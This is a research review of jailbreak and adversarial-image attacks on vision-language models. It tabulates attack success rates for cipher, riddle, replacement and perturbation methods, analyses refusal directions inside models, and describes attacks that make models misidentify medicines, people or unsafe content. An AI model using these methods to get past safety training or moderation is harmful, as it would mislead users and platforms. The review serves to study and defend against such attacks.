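Three language models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled each response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Each response received the majority label, or the lowest label if there was no majority. Azulay and colleagues made five attempts per request and counted a success if at least one response fully complied, which yields higher success rates than a single attempt. For riddles, they counted a success if any combination of the candidate riddles worked.

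The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. The last three rows show older attacks tested on the same models and scored by the same judges.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text | 10.7 | 5.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Cipher, visual | 40.9 | 8.2 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
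| Replacement, text version | 8.1 | 16.9 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Object replacement | 4.1 | 11.5 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Text replacement in images | 12.9 | 14.4 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Riddle, text | 39.6 | 24.5 | 67.9 | not run | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Riddle, visual | 13.8 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| FigStep | 45.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| Hades | 9.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
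| MM-SafetyBench, picture and writing | 11.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 44.6 | 60.8 |

The result in Azulay and colleagues' abstract is the cipher result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which complied with 65 visual requests and 17 typed ones. Nearly half of that difference comes from cybercrime, where the model complied with 24 of 33 visual requests and 2 of the typed ones. For misinformation, it complied with 9 of 27 requests in each version.

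The corresponding rates for GPT-5.2 are 8.2% and 5.7%, or 13 requests against 9, a difference small enough to be chance. Eleven of the 13 requests concerned misinformation. Another was for tools that collect email addresses from websites, so a "success" in this table can be fairly mild.

The older attacks have mostly become less effective, but on Claude Haiku 4.5, the 2023 method of Gong and colleagues still outperformed the new visual cipher, by 45.9% to 40.9%. An evaluation that had dropped the older method as obsolete would have missed the most effective visual attack on that model.

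### Does safety training on text fail to reach images?

Azulay and colleagues conclude that their attacks expose a gap between the modalities, but their table supports this less clearly. In the 23 pairs where the same model faced a visual attack and its text version, the visual attack did better in 11 and the text version in 12. On average, the visual attacks lead by 0.4 percentage points.

The average hides a consistent pattern for the riddles, where text did better than images on all five models tested with both versions, by about 20 points on average. For object replacement, text did better on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and images did better on the other three models. The image version of text replacement did better on four of the six models. The visual cipher also did better on four, but its average lead was only 2.4 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 is excluded.

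A row deserves more weight the more closely its text and image versions match. The ciphers match most closely, because both versions encode the same words and differ in whether the code appears as text or as pictures. The replacement attacks match less closely. A photograph of a workshop and a few sentences about one contain different clues, so a difference in results may come from the clues rather than the modality. The riddles have the same problem, since Azulay and colleagues describe the drawn versions as more abstract and less fully specified.

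With optimised attacks too, a picture can look far more dangerous than text, or only slightly more, depending on the text attack it is compared with. Bailey and colleagues compared their altered images with the strongest text method they knew, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. The images succeeded 92% of the time and the text method 82%. Gong and colleagues tried the same text method on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat, and it succeeded no more than 10% of the time on any of three topics. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gong and colleagues had picked questions that the model never answered when typed plainly.

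The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that a model trained to refuse typed requests may still answer the same requests in a picture. The control by Gong and colleagues showed this for models from 2023, and the cipher result shows it for Claude Haiku 4.5. In an open Qwen model, the internal refusal signal was also weaker for pictures with a replaced object than for openly harmful ones.

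The table does not support the stronger claim that images are generally less well guarded than text. Wang and colleagues describe the asymmetry as holding universally across mainstream models, but GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to the text version in three of its four comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash complied with 89.3% of requests in the typed cipher, which involved no image, so its refusals had failed to extend even to disguised text. For that model and the two Qwen models, disguising a request seems to be a bigger problem than putting it in an image.

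Developers may also have narrowed the gap since 2023 by adding safety tuning with images, since the models in the early experiments had little or none. But the two sets of results come from different attacks and requests, so they can't show how much of the change is due to training.

### When the model misreads the picture

An attack can fail because the model recognises a harmful request and declines it, or because the model doesn't understand the request. An attack success rate counts both as failures, but only the refusal shows that safety training worked. Shayegani and colleagues found that LLaMA-Adapter V2 resisted their images better than LLaVA did, but they did not consider it safer, because it was known to understand images poorly.

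The separation can be written as a product:

s = u × c

Here s is the probability that an attempt succeeds, u the probability that the model understands the request, and c the probability that it complies if it understands. The responses that Azulay and colleagues labelled give a rough estimate of each, assuming the model understood the request in every case not labelled a misunderstanding. The first four columns below are percentages of all attempts, and the last is c.

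| Attack and model | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied | Complied, if understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Visual cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Text riddle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 22.2 | 35.3 |
| Visual riddle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8 | 67.8 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
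| Text riddle, Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 | 33.8 | 54.6 |
| Visual riddle, Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.4 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 56.4 |

The visual cipher cut Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals by about half. Most of the responses that replaced them showed confusion, and only about a fifth fully complied, so the success rate understates how much the cipher weakened refusal. Among the attempts the model understood, it complied more than five times as often as with text.

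Azulay and colleagues say visual riddles succeed less often than written ones because models misunderstand the visual versions. This explains the whole gap for Qwen3-VL-235B, which complied with a little over half of the riddles it understood, whether the clues were drawn or written. It explains only part of the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5, which complied with 16.8% of the drawn riddles it understood and 35.3% of the written ones. For these riddles, Haiku's safeguards seem to have worked better on images than on text.

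These estimates are rough. A model may refuse a puzzle because it looks suspicious, without having solved it, and the puzzles it does solve may be unusually easy or mild. The judges agreed unanimously on 84.3% of the evaluations, but when they disagreed, it was most often over whether a response showed misunderstanding or compliance, the distinction that matters most here. Two of the three judges were also models being tested, although neither could decide a label alone.

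If Qwen3-VL-235B understood every drawn riddle and complied with the same share of those it understood as it does now, the attack's success rate per attempt would rise from about 17% to 56%, with no change in the model's safety training. Azulay and colleagues warn that some attacks that fail today may start to work as models improve.

A more capable model is not necessarily easier to attack, because a model that reads a picture clearly also has a better chance of seeing that the request is harmful, and developers change the safety training between models. Results for two Google models varied by attack. The visual cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests with Gemini 3 Flash but 14.5% with the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, and visual riddles fell from 52.2% to 6.3%. Object replacement fell only from 52.0% to 45.6%, while text replacement in images rose from 32.8% to 48.6%.

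### Newer models and uneven attacks

In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a collection of 47,524 ready-made attacks. They drew up 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, produced the attacks against open models, and tried a fixed set of about 1,100 attacks per method on closed models. One automated classifier judged the responses.

Two of the five methods are BAP, which alters the image and the typed text together, and IDEATOR, which uses a conversation of several turns. The other three put harmful text into pictures. MML splits the meaning between image and text, FC Attack draws the request as a flowchart, and CSDJ surrounds it with distractions. The table shows their success rates in percent, with a simple average of the five at the bottom.

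| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 15.9 | 49.1 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| IDEATOR | 30.5 | 37.8 | 8.8 | 32.6 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| MML | 76.0 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 43.4 |
| FC Attack | 61.0 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 37.0 |
| CSDJ | 78.8 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 66.2 |
| Average | 52.4 | 65.2 | 44.3 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 47.5 |

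MML succeeded on 84.6% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and on 2.8% with Claude Opus 4.7. CSDJ succeeded on about three in four attempts with Opus 4.7, so a developer that tested only with MML would wrongly conclude that the model was nearly immune.

The three Claude models have almost the same average attack success rate, but the rates for individual attacks changed. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, MML's success rate fell from 56.2% to 2.8%, while BAP's rose from 7.9% to 43.6% and IDEATOR's from 8.8% to 32.6%. Anthropic may have trained against something like MML, or a filter may have caught it. Resistance to one visual attack was a poor predictor of resistance to another, even between successive versions of one model.

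Results also varied by subject. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, MML worked on about 1% of requests in the privacy category and 93% of those in the intellectual property category. This gap seems more likely to come from protections for particular subjects, in the model or around it, than from a general weakness in reading pictures safely, which would not produce such a sharp division.

These rates are not comparable with those of Azulay and colleagues, who counted only full compliance. Gallivanone and colleagues report that recent models seldom comply fully and more often include some harmful material in a longer, partly cautious answer, which their classifier can count as a success. They also counted empty responses as failed attacks. Claude models returned many more empty responses than GPT models, probably because of content filters, so the filters may explain part of the difference between the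 two families.

Gallivanone and colleagues interpret the success of attacks that place text inside images as a sign that safety training covers such text poorly. They may well be right, but they did not test the same disguises in typed text, so their results do not show how much of that success depended on the image. The results do show that visual attacks still worked on leading models in 2026.

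## What happens inside a model when an image prevents a refusal

A vision-language model processes its input in layers. At each layer it updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers who run an open model themselves can record its activations and look for patterns that correlate with refusals. They can also change the activations partway through and see whether the answer changes, which gives stronger evidence about causes.

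Much of this research is about whether an image moves a model's activations towards those associated with answering or with refusing. Published results conflict, partly because studies measure different things, but images also seem to make some models more likely to refuse and others less likely.

### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers collect text requests that a model refuses and others that it answers. They record the activations at one layer for the last token of each input, where the model starts producing its answer, and subtract one average from the other:

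r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length 1. The projection of an activation h onto the refusal direction is the dot product h · r̂, a number that measures how far h lies in that direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations for refused requests average (4, 3) and those for answered requests average (1, −1), then r is (3, 4), its length is 5 and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The refused average has a projection of 4.8 and the answered average −0.2, so the halfway point is 2.3. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (4, 3) and attaching an image changes it to (7, −3). Its projection drops from 4.8 to 1.8, which is below the halfway point and therefore on the answered side.

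The image's shift of (3, −6) is the sum of (−1.8, −2.4), which lies along the refusal direction, and (4.8, −3.6), which is at right angles to it. Undoing only the first part returns the projection to 4.8 and keeps everything else the image contributed. Several proposed defences work this way.

The direction influences whether a model refuses. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open text-only chat models. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Han, Choi and Takahashi found in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* (2026) that in vision-language models, such a direction affects refusals inside the language model but not in the vision encoder or projector.

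### Evidence that images move models towards answering

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They compared each request that had an image with a version that had a caption instead, so that both carried similar information. A simple classifier trained on activations from text requests distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. On the versions with images, the same classifier labelled about 95% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

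The cosine similarity between each shift in activations and the direction from unsafe to safe text was above 0.7 for harmful requests that got past the model's refusals, and below 0.2 for those that the model still refused. Even a blank image moved activations somewhat towards the safe side. These findings are correlational. The requests that succeeded may have been milder, for instance, which could affect both the activations and the outcome.

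Their defence is an intervention that removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction, as in the two-number example. On LLaVA-1.5-7B it cut the success rate of the typographic attack by Gong and colleagues from 62.4% to 8.5%. For MM-SafetyBench requests that combined a picture with writing, the rate fell from 70.5% to 43.6%.

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested whether subtracting the average activation shift caused by harmless images restores refusals. A large enough change to a model's activations might restore them just by disrupting the attack, so they also subtracted random directions of the same size. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 15.9% of jailbreak requests with an image, although it had refused all the same requests without one. Subtracting the image shift raised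 this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 15.9%. Across five models and three layers in each, subtracting the image shift restored more refusals than subtracting a random direction in 13 of 15 cases.

Harmless and jailbreak images moved activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.75 to 0.99, but the jailbreak images moved them further on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The shift also partly aligned with a refusal axis computed from text alone, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.35. Yin and colleagues interpret this axis as running from refusal to compliance.

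The size of the recovery depends on what counts as a refusal. The figures above come from looking for typical refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, it also counted deflections and softer refusals. By that standard, the models already refused between 81% and 95% of the requests with images, and the defence added 8 percentage points on average instead of 41. The selection of requests also matters, because the models refused all of them without an image, so adding an image could only lower the refusal rate.

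### Evidence that images move models towards refusing

D'Incà and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images and projected the activations onto a refusal direction taken from text. The activations for both kinds of image projected strongly onto this direction, and the projection barely separated safe images from unsafe ones. The direction mixed information about harm with information about whether an image was present.

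Their remedy is modality centring. They average the activations for pictures of random plain colours, which contain nothing to refuse, and subtract that average from each real image's activation. If the plain pictures project to 3.0, a safe photograph to 2.8 and an unsafe one to 4.5, the centred values for the two photographs are −0.2 and 1.5, which makes the difference in harm visible. After centring in the real models, unsafe images lay closer to the refused text and safe images closer to the answered text.

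They also tested centring as part of an intervention that strengthens refusal whenever an activation lies on the refusal side. With centring, the open model Molmo2 refused 68.1% of unsafe images and 7.3% of safe ones. Without it, the intervention used the raw projection as a sign of danger, and Molmo2 refused 97.1% of unsafe images and 99.2% of safe ones.

### Why the results disagree

Both groups used the last token of the input, so the choice of token does not explain the conflict. The sign of the direction does not explain it either, although it can confuse readers. Zou and colleagues subtract the harmful average from the harmless one. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, but call the result a refusal direction. With this subtraction, a positive projection points towards answering, whereas in the work of D'Incà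 and colleagues it points towards refusal.

A difference in labels matters more. D'Incà and colleagues kept only unsafe text that the model had refused, while Zou and colleagues used harmful text whether or not the model refused it. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about half of the typed MM-SafetyBench requests, so for that model a direction between harmful and harmless text may track harmfulness more than refusal. The studies also used different layers, but D'Incà and colleagues found poor separation across the layers they examined, so a single unusual layer is unlikely to explain the result.

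The two groups also measured different things. Zou and colleagues measured how far an activation moved from its position for a text version of the same request, while D'Incà and colleagues had no text version to compare and measured only where the activation ended up. Both findings could hold if an image lowered a projection from, say, 4.8 to 4.0, which is still high. A high raw projection is also a poor predictor of refusal, since Gemma 3 refused only 18.2% of the unsafe images without any intervention.

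Even so, the models themselves probably differ. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Their measure of the refusal threshold combines both sets of requests:

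c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With text alone, the smallest Qwen3-VL model refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)) = −½ (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. A lower c means more refusals. With the white picture, the model refused 96.8% and 74.1%, and c fell to −1.25.

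The white picture clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings. The threshold became stricter in ten, including Gemma 3 and the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, and looser in seven. One of the seven was Clean, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. This fits the pattern of the earlier studies fairly well, since one group had worked on LLaVA and the other on Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL.

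Architecture alone doesn't determine whether an image makes a model stricter or looser. Another version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, called Mixed, became stricter, as did Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, but Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking became looser. Training seems the most likely cause, though two results fit this explanation less well. InternVL3.5 became looser with reasoning off, although D'Incà and colleagues had found its image activations on the refusal side. For Gemma 3, neutral text of the same length moved the threshold at least as far as the image did, so the effect may come from the longer input.

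Zhang, Feng and colleagues also altered the models' activations directly. In Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, the blank picture raised refusals from 44 to 81 out of 100 harmless requests. Adding the average activation change caused by the picture to requests without one raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with the picture lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Yin and colleagues had restored refusals in other models by subtracting an image's shift, whereas subtracting it here reduced them. Both results are causal, so images don't always push models towards answering.

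In the Clean version of LLaVA, adding a picture reduced refusals of harmful requests from 61.1% to 29.2%. Blocking all later tokens from using information from the image tokens brought refusals back up to 55.0%. Most of the drop therefore depended on that information, even though the picture was blank.

In three of five models, the projection onto the refusal direction moved the same way as the refusals. In the other two, Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA, refusals rose without a matching change in the projection. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) uses a different direction, which runs from inputs that the model refuses to inputs that jailbreak it. This treats a jailbreak as a separate state, which may differ from the state produced by an ordinary harmless request.

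### Pushing activations across the boundary

When an image prevents a refusal, the model's ability to refuse might be missing for inputs with images, or it might be present but inactive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, tested these two explanations on four open models. They computed a safety direction from text and measured how far they had to push a harmless request's activation along it before the model refused. They used the median distance over 20 requests as their estimate of the refusal boundary. They then took 50 harmless requests with images and pushed their activations by that distance along the direction, against it, or at a right angle to it. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused.

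| Push | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the direction | 78 | 68 | 92 | 82 |
| Against it | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Across it | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The figures in the first row are high partly because Zhang, Li and colleagues chose a push size that turned about half of their calibration requests into refusals. The other two rows are more informative because pushes of the same size in other directions had little effect, so the refusals depended on the direction of the push and not just on disturbing the model. A direction learned from text can therefore cause refusals when the input includes an image.

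A separate claim is that harmful requests with images escape refusal because they fall short of the boundary. The evidence for this is correlational. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of harmful requests beyond the boundary fell from 91.6% for text requests to 42.6% for the versions with images, and the refusal rate fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. In LLaVA-1.5, the share beyond the boundary fell from 31.9% to zero, and the refusal rate fell from 41.6% to 0.6%.

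*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) intervened more directly. It took directions from harmful text that the models had refused and added them to the models' internal representations of risky image-text combinations that they had failed to refuse. This raised a refusal score. The score also rose for harmless inputs, but at some layers it rose more for the risky ones.

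Zhang, Li and colleagues found that text and images share a direction but need separate boundaries. This agrees with the case for centring and weakens one part of the evidence from Zou and colleagues. A classifier trained on text may label image inputs as safe partly because images have a different baseline. The effect remains, however, since harmful requests with images often fell short even of the boundary estimated for images.

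The MMAligner method trains a model to move harmful image requests past the boundary while keeping harmless ones where they were. Average refusal of harmful requests with images rose to 99%, and general ability fell by less than 2%. This is a strong practical result, but it tests the mechanism less precisely, because training can change more than the quantity it targets.

### When a model recognises the danger and does not refuse

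Misunderstanding explains few of the failures that Zhang, Li and colleagues studied. A separate model reviewed the four models' responses to the harmful image requests they had not refused. It found that an average of 92% of these responses addressed the request at least in part, so in those cases the models had understood enough to respond to it.

Azulay and colleagues looked for the same separation in their object replacement attack. The weaker refusal signal they found for such pictures appeared in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B. They also examined the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Words for the dangerous object scored highly in layers that process meaning, while scores for words describing the harmless substitute dropped sharply and recovered only at the end.

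These two observations suggest that the model identifies the dangerous meaning but makes its decision after the point where refusal would normally occur. The evidence for this order is preliminary. It comes from two models, and in the logit lens test the task was to describe the object in one word, which differs from carrying out a harmful request. Both observations are also correlational. A stronger test would restore the late refusal activity in a single model and check whether that model then refuses the disguised request.

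In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used interventions to trace a related decision through Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The models had to answer yes or no to whether a picture and a request were safe together. Every picture and request was harmless by itself, but some combinations were unsafe. For example, asking whether one can cross the road now is a safety problem if the traffic light in the picture is red. The researchers built pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differed in one word or one small region of the picture.

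The researchers copied activations from the safe run into the unsafe run at one layer and measured how much of the safe verdict returned:

R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

P is the probability of the answer "safe". If P is 10% for the red light, 90% for the green light and 70% after copying, R is 0.75, so the copied activations restored three quarters of the difference.

The information that determined the verdict was in the edited part of the picture in early layers, in the text after the picture in middle layers, and in the final token in later layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B and picture pairs, it moved to the final token at layer 44 of 64. Across the models, copying the final token's activation before this move restored at most 3% of the safe verdict on average, while copying it afterwards restored at least 91%.

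At the takeover layer, text and pictures shared a verdict direction. A direction computed from pairs that differed in wording could change the verdict on pairs that differed in their pictures, and vice versa. Removing this direction around that layer left at most 28% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, whereas removing random directions left at least 92%.

The three models judged an unsafe picture to be safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they correctly answered a separate question about the edited detail, such as whether the light was red. They had perceived the detail, but their representations of the text after the picture encoded the hazard only weakly. For 59 of the missed hazards, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues strengthened the attention from that text to the parts of the picture that pushed those representations most towards a verdict of "unsafe". This corrected 32 of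 the 59, while the best alternative method corrected 18.

These results cover yes-or-no safety judgements about everyday hazards and do not cover refusals or jailbreaks. Moving activations along the verdict direction towards "unsafe" also raised the share of free-form answers that warned of a risk, from 42–53% to 60–82% depending on the model. But a model can warn about a danger and still help with the request, so whether recognising harm leads to refusal needs a separate test.

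## When an altered image makes a model reason about the wrong scene

An altered image can produce a dangerous answer without weakening a model's safety training. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested this with Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. They altered a photograph of its packaging so that vision encoders gave it a vector close to that of a prenatal supplement, then asked six models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of them answered yes in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the medicine and gave a warning.

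For the supplement, yes would have been a reasonable answer. The language model received misleading vectors and responded to them as its training intended.

### Borrowing a model's authority

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues call this AI authority laundering. The attacker uses a trusted model to gain acceptance for a false claim that few people would believe from a stranger, or for a picture that a platform would reject. A model has epistemic authority when people believe what it tells them. It has compliance authority when a platform treats the model's willingness to process content as evidence that the content is harmless. Both depend on a good reputation, so a more honest and careful model can be more useful to this attacker.

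To succeed, an attack must produce a response that serves the attacker, and an observer must see what the attacker intends them to see. These two conditions take a different form in each of the four families of attack.

| Family | What the model does for the attacker | What the observer sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative manipulation | Asserts something false or dangerous | An ordinary picture on the topic | An acne medicine passes for a prenatal supplement |
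| Identity manipulation | Links a person to a false claim | An ordinary picture of a person or news story | A report of a drug arrest appears to be about Elon Musk |
| Commercial fraud | Recommends the attacker's product | A routine product photograph | A cheap watch passes for a Rolex |
| Evasion of safety filters | Accepts forbidden content | The forbidden content | An explicit picture passes for a doll |

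The first three families exploit epistemic authority, and the last exploits compliance authority. In the watch example, every model recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the photograph of the cheaper watch, every model recommended that one instead.

Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused to make new pictures of ten public figures. After Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered the input photographs to resemble AI-generated faces, the model accepted 86% of the requests, and most of the resulting pictures they checked showed the real public figure. They suggest this happens because the decision to allow a request depends on the photograph's altered vector, while the image generator reproduces what is visible in the photograph.

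### What perfect control of perception would allow

To work out the limits of these attacks, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues imagine an attacker with complete control over what a model perceives, which they call a perception oracle. This attacker shows people one picture and gives the model another, x*, and the model answers honestly about x*. In some settings the attacker also chooses the question q. A real perturbation only approximates this substitution, while the oracle achieves it exactly. The oracle's best chance of getting the answer a is therefore

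max over x* of pθ(a | x*, q)

If no picture would lead an honest model to give that answer, no attack that works only through perception can obtain it.

Suppose an attacker wants people to believe that Elon Musk has died. A user asks a model with access to current news, "Who died today?" The attacker can choose any picture, but no picture would make "Elon Musk" an honest answer, because the news doesn't report his death.

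The attacker can do better by also choosing the question. They alter a picture of a headline about a famous billionaire's death so that the model processes it as a photograph of Elon Musk, then post it and ask who it is. The model answers "Elon Musk", which would be correct for that photograph. People see the answer next to the headline and conclude that Musk is dead, although the answer doesn't mention a death. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues demonstrated this version on Grok, the model built into the social network X.

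The oracle is an upper bound only for attacks on perception. An image that also weakened refusals, as the images of Qi and colleagues did, might elicit answers that a model with intact refusals would not give.

### How close real attacks come

Real attackers approximate the oracle much as Shayegani and colleagues did, by moving an image's vector towards that of a target. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues did this with several public encoders at once. They had no access to the weights of the models they attacked, so they relied on the altered images transferring to those models, which tends to work better for misperception than for image jailbreaks. They chose this method, which dates from 2016, to establish a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

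The headline success rate of 22% to 100% across six models combines two quite different tests. The higher rates come from the explicit pictures described earlier, where an image generator only had to accept a request. The lower rates come from an identity test, where a model had to name the specific wrong person the researchers had chosen. They made 90 altered photographs by pairing each of ten public figures with each of the other nine. The table shows the results in percent.

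| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 22.2 |

This test excluded GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they declined to identify people. But they did not always decline. When shown an altered screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both named Musk in every attempt, even though the article named Ahn.

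Hiding what is in a picture is clearly easier than substituting something specific. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, also found this when they tested four small open models on randomly paired photographs. Their perturbations made the models misdescribe the original in at least 93% of cases, but produced a description of the chosen target in only about 2% to 47%, depending on the model and the size of the perturbation. Phi-3.5-Vision would look very robust in a test that counted only descriptions of the chosen target, which attacks produced about 2% of the time, but it misdescribed the original at least 93% of the time.

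To evade moderation, an attacker may only need to make a model miss the unsafe content in a picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content or other unsafe material. Across four categories, GPT-5.5 detected an average of 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

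One of the experiments by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues is harder to interpret. They altered eight photographs of historical events to match the phrase "fake news", then asked six models whether the photographs were authentic. The share of attempts in which a model called the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. But ChatGPT rejected the moon landing photograph on the grounds that it looked altered or synthetic, and it had been altered. Altering the same photographs to match a neutral target would show how much of the effect came from the phrase and how much from visible traces of tampering.

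Text in the picture makes these attacks harder. The attack on the medicine packaging needed a perturbation limit of 32, compared with 8 for most of the other pictures. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Asking what the article said about the person also led to the correct name. A user can therefore sometimes expose the substitution by asking about the text instead of the whole picture.

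### Newer models and smaller perturbations

These attacks can still fool the strongest recent models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 100 pairs of pictures with a perturbation limit of 16. As scored by a judge model, the description matched the target closely enough in 60% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a stricter measure, which required the answer to match every keyword that people had chosen for the target picture, the attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra in only 20% of cases, so many of the successes on that model were approximate.

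Attack success depends heavily on the perturbation limit. Nie and colleagues' average success rate across six commercial models rose from 47.7% at a limit of 8 to 81.4% at a limit of 16. Zhao and colleagues found that, at a limit of 4, all the transfer attacks they tried remained weak against the two GPT-6 models.

Small perturbations become much more effective when the attacker has the model's weights. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) aligned the vectors for each part of the source picture with those for the same part of the target. They counted a complete replacement only if the model named the target, confirmed it was present and denied that the original object was. With perturbations limited to 4, this worked for 38.2% of pictures on Qwen3-VL. Closed models may therefore resist small perturbations in good part because their weights are secret,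 and their resistance does not show that they perceive pictures more reliably.

For video, the same method achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of cases at a limit of only 1. The videos and pictures came from different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also fed the altered files directly to the model, whereas compression on a real platform might destroy such small changes.

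### When two scenes mix

Many attacks that fall short of complete replacement still change what the model describes. At a limit of 4, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target's presence in 80.6% of the altered pictures, about twice the rate of complete replacement. In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps to resemble a picture of a tabby cat, and the model described a tabby cat on those steps.

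Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call this semantic fusion. They also altered a film scene to resemble a video of someone peeling potatoes. The model described a woman outdoors, as in the film, peeling something with a knife, as in the target. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither video. Such cases count as successful attacks if the test checks only for target content. A strict test for replacement counts them as failures, even though the user still gets a coherent description of something that never happened.

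Reasoning for longer does not reliably correct the mistake. On GPT-5.5, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 64% of the time with reasoning off and 70% with high reasoning effort. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that more reasoning protects the model. The longer chain of thought still relies on the same altered image vectors.

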